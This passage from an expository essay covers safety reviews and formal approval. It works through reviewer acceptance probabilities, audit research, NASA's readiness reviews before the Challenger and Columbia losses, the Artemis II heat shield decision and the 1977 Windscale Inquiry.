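| Safe systems accepted (of 900) | 882 | 882 |
| Unsafe systems accepted (of 100) | 90 | 20 |
| All systems accepted | 972 | 902 |
| Chance that an accepted system is safe | 90.7% | 97.8% |
| Chance that a rejected system is safe | 64.3% | 18.4% |

The lenient reviewer's acceptance raises confidence from 90% to about 90.7%, while the strict reviewer's raises it to about 97.8%, even though the two acceptance letters may have identical wording.

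Before review, the odds that the system is safe are 9 to 1. Approval multiplies those odds by the chance that the reviewer accepts a safe system divided by the chance that the reviewer accepts an unsafe one. The lenient reviewer accepts 98% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, so approval raises the odds only to 9.8 to 1 (a ratio of about 1.09). The strict reviewer also accepts 98% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones, so approval raises the odds to about 44 to 1 (a ratio of 4.9). The public therefore learns little from how often a reviewer approves safe systems unless it also knows how often the reviewer approves unsafe ones.

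People show probative blindness when they treat the lenient reviewer's letter as if the strict one had signed it. Every document in the file is genuine, but they underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of four, believing it is about 2.2% when it is about 9.3%.

Outsiders rarely know how often a reviewer passes unsafe systems, but they may be able to count rejections, and this sets a limit. If a reviewer rejects only 2% of systems, then even if every one of those 20 systems was unsafe, 80 unsafe systems remain among the 980 accepted. Acceptance can't push confidence above 900/980, or about 91.8%. (Here a "rejection" should include sending a case back and getting a real change to the equipment. Plenty of good reviewers refuse very little because they settle the problems earlier.)

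Sending a case back can also weaken a review if the company's consultants rewrite the document without changing the equipment. If the strict reviewer has an independent 20% chance of accepting each submission for an unsafe system, that system has about a 49% chance of acceptance within three attempts. Confidence that an accepted system is safe then falls from 97.8% to about 94.8%.

The table assumes that the systems don't change, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters claim, which is that engineers find and repair problems while writing a safety case. Suppose they repair 50 of the 100 unsafe systems this way. Then 950 of the 1,000 systems, or 95%, are safe before review. Among the systems that the lenient reviewer accepts, the share is about 95.4%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the engineers' repairs and very little from the review.

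### What happens in workplaces

Some researchers have looked for these problems in ordinary safety management, mostly in Australia. Their main distinction is between "safety work", which is whatever people do in the name of safety, such as meetings, risk assessments and audits, and "the safety of work", which is whether the people doing the job are likely to get hurt. Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, ask Australian inspectors what evidence they have that the pressure they put on companies about management systems and risk assessments reaches the front line.

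Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, offer a theory of how a safety document can make things worse. Such documents have several purposes, and some have little to do with controlling a hazard, such as getting work past an obstacle like a clause in a contract. For example, a contractor might not be allowed to use a crane until the client has received a lifting plan. If the contractor changes the date on last month's plan and sends it in, and the client lets the work start, they have satisfied a rule meant to make someone think about the lift, although no one has done so.

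*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) concluded that audits provide comfort more than treatment for serious safety problems. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) draws on that study and earlier research to explain one way this happens. Auditors often use generic criteria that don't match a company's risks, so the resulting corrective actions miss the real problem. Directors who rely on a single audit see only a small part of what goes on.

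Safety practitioners disagree about how seriously to take Hutchinson's finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters. When Bateman asked readers of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard about it, one consultant answered that experience, including a fatality, had confirmed it. Others thought the criticism was misplaced, because audits exist to give assurance and the people who know the work are better placed to find hazards. That division of labor is reasonable, but if auditors don't look for hazards, their assurance is only as good as someone else's search for them.

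Practitioners in a survey described in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* were more positive. A sizable majority thought audits offered more than supported self-assessment, because auditors probe hard enough to uncover major hazards a site hadn't known about. Respondents were more divided over whether people expect too much of audits and whether audits have too few successes to show. About 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed. Risktec is a consultancy, and people who work with audits have some interest in thinking well of them, but they are also the people who would remember a hazard that an audit found.

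Most respondents to a maritime survey in Nautilus Federation's *When sea safety becomes unsafe* said they spent a lot of time on paperwork, some of it duplicated or unrealistic. Senior officers were the least likely to feel free to do the things they considered important to safety. This looks like the diversion of effort that Bromley and Powell predicted, but the evidence is the officers' own account of what they would otherwise have done.

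None of this research compares accident rates at similar sites with and without audits. Wassenaar tries comparing countries instead. From 2016, New Zealand required company directors to actively check that their businesses met safety law, and many used audits to do it. Between 2016 and 2022, New Zealand workers were still about twice as likely to die at work as Australian workers and seven times as likely as workers in the United Kingdom.

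This poor record doesn't show that the audits were useless. New Zealand's rate fell by about a quarter over the period, from 23.9 to 17.8 deaths per million people of working age, while Australia's barely changed. New Zealand also modeled its law on those of the two safer countries. Wassenaar proposes better audits, in which auditors talk to groups of workers and compare procedures with actual practice. He also calls for more research on whether the directors' duty has any effect.

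### In defense of formality

However, a commitment made for show can become real. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting system for appearances while continuing to allocate money as before. But the agency needed staff to run the system, and the people it recruited believed in the system. As they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest.

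*Culture follows structure*, from England's health service safety investigator, HSSIB, makes a broader version of this claim. It attributes enormous reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail to making formal safety management a legal requirement, with named people accountable at the top. On this view, hospital staff who keep quiet about danger are responding sensibly to the system around them, and changing the structure changes the behavior. HSSIB may well be right about the direction of the effect, but aircraft, reactors and railway signals also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in harm came from the structure.

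Safety cases can bring practice closer to policy. Where an accepted case binds the duty holder, as it does offshore, inspectors can enforce a promise that a manager made to please the regulator. But enforcement doesn't correct a procedure that was wrong to begin with, and can make it harder to abandon.

The other reply is that paperwork lets people who never meet work together safely, which Meyer and Rowan never denied. Cullen concluded that the night shift on Piper Alpha had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its pressure safety valve. A permit system exists to pass on that information between shifts, and the workers would have been much better off with more reliable paperwork.

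This is a strong defense of documents that people use to do their jobs. Workers handle permits every shift, so somebody can notice the trouble a bad permit system causes, even if managers don't fix it, as at Occidental. But a safety case can go unread, as the Nimrod's largely did, without disrupting anyone's work.

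## Flight readiness reviews before the Challenger and Columbia losses

Before every space shuttle launch, managers and engineers from NASA and its contractors worked through the documents that cleared the shuttle to fly, in a series of meetings called flight readiness reviews. Anyone presenting a known fault had to explain why the shuttle could safely fly with it. NASA still lost Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, with seven astronauts on each, to faults that earlier reviews had discussed and accepted.

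A readiness review covers a single flight, but otherwise it resembles the acceptance of a safety case. The claim is that the shuttle is ready, the argument is a "rationale" for flying with each known problem, and the evidence comes from tests and previous flights. Because NASA held a review before every launch, we can trace how its idea of an acceptable fault changed over time.

### How NASA cleared a shuttle for launch

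The reviews had four levels, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. Morton Thiokol did this for the two solid rocket boosters. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed the contractors' work, with Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama responsible for the boosters. The shuttle program manager in Houston then collected the certifications at Level II, and NASA's head of space flight chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. From 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team was in charge and dealt with any late issues.

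NASA also had specific terms for problems. An *anomaly* was unexpected behavior on a flight, which staff had to log, track and explain. A *Criticality 1* part had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed, while a *1R* part had a backup. A *waiver* was formal permission to fly with a part that did not meet a requirement. A *launch constraint* was an unsolved problem that, on paper, blocked launches until engineers fixed it or gave good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. A problem was *closed* when a review board agreed that engineers had dealt with it, normally by correcting it and checking that the correction worked.

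The people at Level I could not examine thousands of parts themselves, so they depended on the levels below to decide what counted as an anomaly and whether it was serious enough to report to them.

### The booster seals

Thiokol built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside, with putty in front of them as a heat barrier. The second ring was a backup for the first. NASA called the joints that workers closed at the launch site "field joints". Another joint attached the nozzle.

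In 1977 engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water under pressure. Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but it opened the joint slightly, so the second O-ring might lose contact with the metal just when it was needed. Leon Ray and other Marshall engineers called the design unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the effect would cause significant trouble, and NASA kept the design.

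In 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, with the "R" indicating a backup, while acknowledging in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure rose. Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982. Shuttle rules required the joint to have a backup, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials told the commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied this. Many managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

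By then the first damage had already appeared. These five flights did the most to change how managers reasoned about it:

| Launch | Joint temperature | What inspectors found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Did not raise it at any level of the next review |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that more erosion was possible |
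| January 1985 | 53°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Called it an acceptable risk |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the second ring had lost 0.032 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints | Left it out of the next Level I review |

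After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The original design had allowed no erosion, but managers now had a limit that later flights could stay within.

The engineers also attributed the damage to the leak test, in which workers blew air between the two rings of each joint. At low pressure the putty could hide a badly seated ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure, knowing that this would blow more holes in the putty and expose the rings to more jets of gas. Inspectors had found damage in only one field joint over the first nine flights. Once the test pressure for field joints reached 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had damage there. The trade was defensible,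 since a badly seated ring was worse than a scorched one. But the higher pressure probably made a second cause harder to see, because the engineers already had a good explanation for the increase in damage.

The second cause was cold. After the flight of January 1985, the coldest up to then, Thiokol wrote that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the first ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, presented this at an intermediate review in an 18-page briefing. By Level I, the briefing had been cut to a single page with no mention of temperature, in which the risk was described as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," although NASA had formally withdrawn its claim of redundancy two years earlier.

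The nozzle joint damage from April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but it did not. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should be suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that the nozzle's leak test had used too low a pressure to catch a bad ring, and that the field joints were already tested at the higher pressure. His answer was reasonable for that ring but did not address the concern about cold.

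Mulloy then waived his own launch constraint six times in a row. He took it to mean that he had to present the latest data at each review and show that the damage was within past experience. Nobody at Level I or Level II knew of the constraint, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to Level II. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, later found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to him, so no record of it carried over from one flight to the next.

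In August 1985, outside the flight readiness reviews, Marshall and Thiokol managers gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring erosion. They recommended speeding up work on a fix but said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing alone should have stopped the next flight.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems, though its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Mulloy said he had rejected the request but staff had mistakenly marked the problem closed, which kept it out of Challenger's review. The entry marking it closed is dated 23 January 1986, eight days after the Level I review, so it cannot fully explain the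 omission. An entry from 18 December recording Thiokol's request may also have kept the problem out of the review. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick and did not mention the O-rings.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the night in Florida would be far colder than the night before any previous launch. That evening they spoke by telephone with NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center.

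Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower to move into the gap as the joint opened. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. Boisjoly was confident only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition that the second ring would seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

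Some evidence supported Mulloy. Gas had leaked past a ring at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause of leaks, and rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a temperature limit for the joints on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He acknowledged that he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that Thiokol's reasoning appalled him, but that he would not launch over the company's objection.

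Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president responsible for the boosters, said he could not recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and the discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until it was clear that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA and faxed a signed copy.

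Lund told the Rogers Commission that at every earlier review, Thiokol had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. The night before the Challenger launch, it found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. Nobody had decided to change the burden of proof, and Lund noticed the change only days later. A safety case presumes that a system is dangerous until shown otherwise, which is meant to prevent such a shift.

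The disagreement then went no higher than Marshall. Mulloy and his superior spoke to Aldrich shortly before midnight about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the question belonged to his own level and had been settled there. The launch director and the head of space flight did not know of Thiokol's objection either. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

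Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. A field joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### Damage and temperature

The commission found that managers had mistakenly judged the effect of temperature by comparing only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

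Inspectors could examine the boosters from 23 of those 24 flights and found field-joint damage on seven. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is about 1 in 250. (That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from looking at the data.)

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller reanalysis. They fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of O-ring damage on the 23 flights, then estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%, still very high for a crewed launch. The 13% is uncertain because the coldest flight in their data had joints 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's.

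If the estimate is roughly right, Challenger would probably have returned safely. Reviewers could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time someone raised concerns about the cold.

In an introduction reprinted in Cherry's University of Waterloo teaching handout, *Challenger*, the statisticians write that a plot of only the damaged flights played an important part in the teleconference. This has become a standard lesson in how to draw a graph. But according to the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, none of the charts that night plotted damage against temperature, and the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights. Boisjoly had listed the data they needed the previous September. He co-wrote the journal version of this defense (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002), so he was defending his own conduct. Even so, the defense fits his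 testimony that he had been asking for data and had none to quantify his concern.

On this account, the engineers did not have the pattern in front of them, because Thiokol and NASA had never compiled the temperatures from four years of launches. They had not considered temperature important until the flight of January 1985.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the launch, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations in the commission's report and found that all of them had complied with NASA's rules. Waivers, for example, were a formal NASA procedure with its own paperwork and signatures, though to an outsider the word suggests setting a safety rule aside.

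Vaughan called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat an unexpected fault as expected and acceptable because it has not yet caused a disaster. In her account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew, and each successful flight made the accepted damage part of the normal experience against which engineers judged the next sign.

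Each decision about the O-rings was modest and came with a technical reason that most of the participants believed. Boisjoly himself told the commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn makes a player more confident about the next.

NASA followed its procedures and still accepted more and more risk, a gap between means and ends in Bromley and Powell's terms. The next reviewer would have found a signed waiver and a properly documented rationale.

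### Foam

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, and Columbia was lost 17 years later to a fault that dated from the first shuttle flight. Insulating foam coated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, because the tiles and panels that protected the shuttle on its return were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark some of them. But foam came off on the first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

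The largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where the tank joined the shuttle's nose. In 1983 a piece 19 inches long came off, and NASA recorded an anomaly. The shuttle managers closed the anomaly before the next flight by reporting that they had repaired the damaged tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office acknowledged a danger by calling the damage an "accepted risk", while another called foam loss "not a flight or safety issue".

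A serious warning came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis. Engineers counted 707 marks on the shuttle and found a tile missing. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and Atlantis's commander thought the heat might have burned through without the plate.

On 7 October 2002, foam from the bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters and left a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing the foam loss as an anomaly, as managers had done with every other bipod foam loss they knew about. The program's control board declined and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The answer was due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

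At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued for continuing to fly. He said that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the design of the ramp had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher than before. The board found that the design had changed. It also pointed out that "no higher than before" could equally mean that the chance was as high as on flights that had lost foam.

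The 112 flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The board later estimated that the left bipod ramp shed foam on about one flight in ten, so there had been perhaps 11 chances for a large piece to hit something vital. Even if each had carried a 1 in 12 chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been about a 38% chance of no loss in all 11.

NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would lose no foam from the same area. It reached that figure partly by counting only the flights since the last foam loss it knew of, and by including the right-hand ramp, which had never lost any foam.

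Participants in the review decided to call foam loss an "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a risk that engineers understood and whose causes were unlikely to recur. But the investigation into the cause had barely begun, and foam kept coming off.

Columbia's review documents did not discuss the October foam strike, because the rules required discussion only of open anomalies and NASA had classed the strike as an action. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Managers saw the strike on film the next day but declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit. They treated the damage as a repair to make after landing, and the October rationale gave them a precedent for this. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed the shuttle.

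The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", in a statement carried by Spaceflight Now. Its chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organizational cause was the loss of NASA's system of checks and balances, according to Warwick in Flight International.

### Habit or pressure

Vaughan spoke to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and *History As Cause* (2003), the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, uses her phrase "normalization of deviance". In both cases NASA flew with damage that its own design rules ruled out, counted each safe landing as evidence that the damage was acceptable, and kept flying while engineers looked for a fix. Once managers had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly, and had classified the October 2002 foam strike as an "action" rather than an anomaly, the rules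 no longer required anyone to bring these problems to the highest review.

Engineers explicitly recommended against launching Challenger, and managers persuaded Thiokol to withdraw the recommendation. Nobody opposed Columbia's launch as strongly over foam, and the sharpest disagreement came when the shuttle was in orbit and engineers wanted pictures of its wing. The technical argument for launching Challenger was also better supported. Mulloy had calculations, tests and a margin, though the margin was thin and depended on the ring sealing. The rationale for flying after October 2002 contained no engineering analysis.

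Some critics think Vaughan's explanation excuses the managers. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had replaced power with culture. On this view, managers with a schedule to keep overruled engineers who had told them not to launch, and the decision can be explained without a theory of gradual drift. The Rogers Commission had similarly found that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves during the teleconference "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

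There is considerable evidence of pressure before the Challenger loss, including the waiver that NASA approved days before a launch, Mulloy's remark about April, and the request to close a problem that nobody had solved. The evidence for Columbia is also considerable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes "intense schedule pressure" from a fixed date for delivering a section of the International Space Station. NASA could not have met that date if the next flight after the October strike had slipped past early December.

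Vaughan traced the pressure to launch to bargains that NASA's leaders had made with Congress and the White House years earlier, which committed the agency to a cheap shuttle that flew often. By 1986, she argued, those commitments had shaped what engineers and managers regarded as a good enough reason to delay, so they did not see the decision as a choice between the schedule and the crew. She also thought that deliberate gambling made little sense, since an accident would harm NASA far more than a postponement. Managers did postpone launches, including Challenger's on 27 January because of crosswinds.

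The crosswinds support Vaughan only partly, because there was a written limit for wind but none for cold joints. Her account is the more convincing one for 1981 to 1984, when engineers and managers mostly agreed that the erosion was tolerable. It is weaker for the last six months, because by then Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in writing that a failure could kill the crew, and another engineer had told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. Managers who went ahead after these warnings made a choice, even if years of accepting damage had made it feel ordinary.

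The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, NASA needed different managers, or engineers with the power to stop a launch. If nobody could see any more that safety was being traded away, new managers would inherit the same signed rationales and draw the same conclusions. The loss of Columbia is some evidence for the second explanation, since it happened under different managers after a major reform.

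### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022. The heat shield on its Orion capsule was supposed to char and wear away evenly during the return to Earth, but pieces of charred material broke off in more than 100 places. The capsule landed safely, and NASA said a crew would have been unharmed. The next mission, Artemis II, was to carry four astronauts, and its capsule already had the same kind of heat shield.

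NASA spent about two years looking for the cause before it decided what to do. In December 2024 it announced that gas had built up inside the heat shield and cracked it, because parts of the material did not let the gas escape. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again. Between the two descents, the outer layer did not char fast enough to open a path for the gas. An independent team agreed with this explanation. NASA decided to keep the existing shield, change the capsule's path through the atmosphere, and make later shields differently.

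That argument was better than the one managers accepted in October 2002, because NASA had found a cause and reproduced it on the ground before it committed a crew, and it changed the flight to reduce the danger. But it was still an argument for flying with a part that had not behaved as its designers intended, and replacing the part would have meant a long delay.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, objected publicly. He did not believe NASA understood the cracking well enough to predict it, and he thought the agency was reasoning as it had in the shuttle years. In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, arranged a meeting at which Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, could question the engineers. Olivas, who had earlier been uneasy about the shield, supported the flight, but Camarda was not persuaded. Isaacman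 said he had full confidence in the shield, and NASA went ahead with the flight.

In this case the head of the agency heard the objection in person and made the decision under his own name, whereas the objection from Thiokol's engineers did not reach anyone with the authority to stop the launch.

Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026, and its crew landed safely. The landing is weak evidence about who was right, because a heat shield with a serious flaw could easily have survived one flight.

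## How formal approval ends disputes about risk

Jared Isaacman's decision to fly Artemis II ended the dispute over the heat shield, but it did not persuade Charles Camarda. NASA had to fly the capsule or leave it on the ground, so somebody had to choose while informed people still disagreed. Scholars call the end of a dispute *closure*, whether it comes from evidence, procedure or authority. Accepting a safety case also produces closure. Critics complain that people later forget whether the evidence settled the dispute.

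### Evidence and procedure

Much of this vocabulary comes from an American research project of 1978 to 1982, in which more than 30 scholars studied how controversies end. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan published the results as *Scientific Controversies* (1987). In his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, Tom Beauchamp points out that the word "closure" covers both disputes that reach a final resolution and disputes that end without reaching resolution or truth.

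*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) summarizes the five kinds of closure that Beauchamp distinguished. The examples here come from an imagined dispute over whether the two sensors on the propane tank could fail together.

| Kind of closure | How the dispute ends | On the propane tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning show who is right | Engineers cut the shared power supply and both sensors stop |
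| Consensus | The parties agree that the results are good enough, without decisive proof | Everyone accepts ten years of clean test records |
| Procedural | Somebody applies rules fixed in advance, and the result counts as final | The regulator accepts the safety case |
| Natural death | People lose interest or move on | The company scraps the tank |
| Negotiation | The parties make a deal | The company fits a third sensor and the union drops its complaint |

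The first row is the only one in which the losing side necessarily has a reason to change its mind. The regulator's acceptance might be based on excellent evidence, but it adds no evidence of its own.

Vallverdú adds that a dispute can also close by imitation, when regulators copy another country's decision. In 1969 the United States banned the artificial sweetener cyclamate after experiments on rats. Within 72 hours Sweden and Finland were preparing to do the same without running their own tests, while Spain continued to sell it. The American experiments had used a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, so further tests could have checked whether cyclamate alone was harmful.

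People can disagree about whether evidence or procedure ended a dispute. Two clinical trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found that large doses of vitamin C did not help cancer patients, and most doctors think the trials settled the question. In a 1995 survey of research on controversies, Martin and Richards also describe another reading, in which the medical establishment ended the dispute by denying the chemist Linus Pauling a platform for his criticisms and blocking further trials. Both readings could be partly true, since a good trial can give people a reason to stop listening to objections they should have heard.

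### The Windscale Inquiry

In 1977 the British government held a public inquiry into a plan to build the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Windscale, the site of the 1957 reactor fire. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), which ran the site, wanted the plant to separate the uranium and plutonium in used reactor fuel from the waste. Plutonium can be used to make bombs, but BNFL hoped that it would one day fuel fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume.

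The county council was inclined to approve the plan. But in December 1976 the public learned that radioactive water had leaked from a storage silo at the site, and Peter Shore, the environment secretary, took over the decision. He appointed a judge, Roger Parker, to hold the inquiry, with a radiation specialist and a chemical engineer to advise him. Witnesses testified under oath and faced cross-examination.

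At the start of *The Windscale Inquiry*, Parker (1978) reduced the matter to three questions. Should Britain reprocess its own oxide fuel, the kind its newer reactors used? If so, should it do this at Windscale? And should the plant be about twice the size Britain needed, so that it could also take foreign fuel?

The inquiry's official terms were very broad. They covered public safety, the environment, jobs, traffic and "other aspects of the national interest", and Parker also heard evidence on nuclear weapons, terrorism and civil liberties. He sat for 100 days and heard 146 witnesses.

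Three matters stayed outside Parker's inquiry. BNFL had applied only for outline permission, so much of the detailed design did not yet exist. It had not compared other sites, which the law did not require. Parker also declined to rule on whether reprocessing was morally right, which was the central question for many objectors.

Evidence closed some of the disputes. One objector suggested that radioactive tritium from Windscale had contaminated lakes that supplied Manchester. Parker ordered tests, which found so little that a person would have to drink at least 10,000 liters a day to reach the recommended limit. Another claim concerned Isle of Man potatoes grown with contaminated seaweed, and there the limit worked out at 30 tonnes of potatoes a day. Greenhalgh, in *After Parker* (1978), gives both results and counts the tests among the inquiry's successes. (He had been director of the British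 Nuclear Forum, so he was not a neutral judge.)

Parker reported in January 1978 and backed the plant. He accepted BNFL's estimate that discharges from the whole site, including THORP, would expose the public to about a tenth of the permitted dose, or less than a fifth at worst. He wrote that a tenth of the limit was about half the extra natural radiation a Londoner would receive after moving from a brick house to a granite one in Aberdeen. He criticized both sides, faulting a film that used flames from a Sheffield coke works to illustrate the Windscale fire, and officials who called doses a "small fraction" of the limit when the people who ate the most local fish had received 34% and then 44% of it.

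Normally the environment secretary would then have decided alone, but Shore took the case to the House of Commons. According to the UK Parliament's record of the debate on 22 March 1978, he told members that the planning application was "patently of small importance" compared with the national and international issues behind it, such as how much nuclear power Britain would need. Members voted in favor of the plant by 186 to 56 that day and by 224 to 80 on 15 May.

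### Wynne's ritual argument

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, took a prominent part in the inquiry for a group of objectors called the Network for Nuclear Concern. He later criticized the inquiry in *Rationality and Ritual*, first published in 1982, as a ritual whose rules and scope the authorities had set in advance.

On Wynne's account, some objectors feared particular doses of radiation, but many distrusted the nuclear industry and its regulators, or wanted a society that used less energy. A judge can find as a fact that the air in a village meets a limit, but not that a society should use less energy. So a hearing modeled on a court turns the broad disagreement into a series of narrow questions, and the side with better answers wins. Its opponents then appear to have been wrong about the facts, when they may only have lost a political argument. Wynne argues that the decision gained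 its authority through this process.

Wynne's (1983) best example, in *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, concerns Ravenglass, a village on an estuary near the discharge pipe. Objectors questioned a government scientist about how well contamination there was understood, and the scientist confirmed that certain measurements had never been made. Parker took this as an allegation that the air was unsafe, adjourned the hearing and ordered measurements. The levels were well below the limit, and people accused the objectors of scaremongering. But the objectors had been arguing that the monitoring was inadequate, and Parker's need to order measurements rather supported that.

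Parker's action was still reasonable from the villagers' point of view. They were breathing the air, and they cooperated with a month of sampling. The test was worth doing, but it did not address the question the objectors had raised.

Wynne also cites a review of American lawsuits over cancer deaths. Courts upheld claims that a blow had caused a tumor more often than claims about long exposure to known carcinogens, though science supported only the second kind. He thinks courts trust causes they can picture more than causes that show up only as probabilities. If so, judges are poorly suited to weigh a small chance of a large accident.

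Parker's treatment of public opinion also supports Wynne's case. Parker wrote that he could not accurately assess how strong or common hostility to nuclear power was, and he gave no weight to the opinion polls before him. A few paragraphs later he was "satisfied on the evidence" that hostility was not widespread enough to justify refusing permission. Parker had to decide how much hostility would justify refusal, but he presented that decision as a finding.

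Others have defended the inquiry. Counsel for Friends of the Earth, one of the main objectors, praised its "total integrity and independence" in his closing speech, and the group accused Parker of "marked asymmetry of judgement" only after he had ruled against it. The MP Arthur Palmer said the same people would have applauded Parker if he had ruled the other way. Palmer was probably right, but Wynne objects to turning a political choice into a question of fact, and that objection would also apply to a ruling against BNFL.

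Seventeen of the objectors' witnesses wrote to The Times to complain that Parker had misrepresented or ignored their evidence. Greenhalgh replies that a judge who has to choose between two cases must prefer one side's evidence. He thinks it was right for an inquiry to establish the facts and for elected members of parliament to weigh the values.

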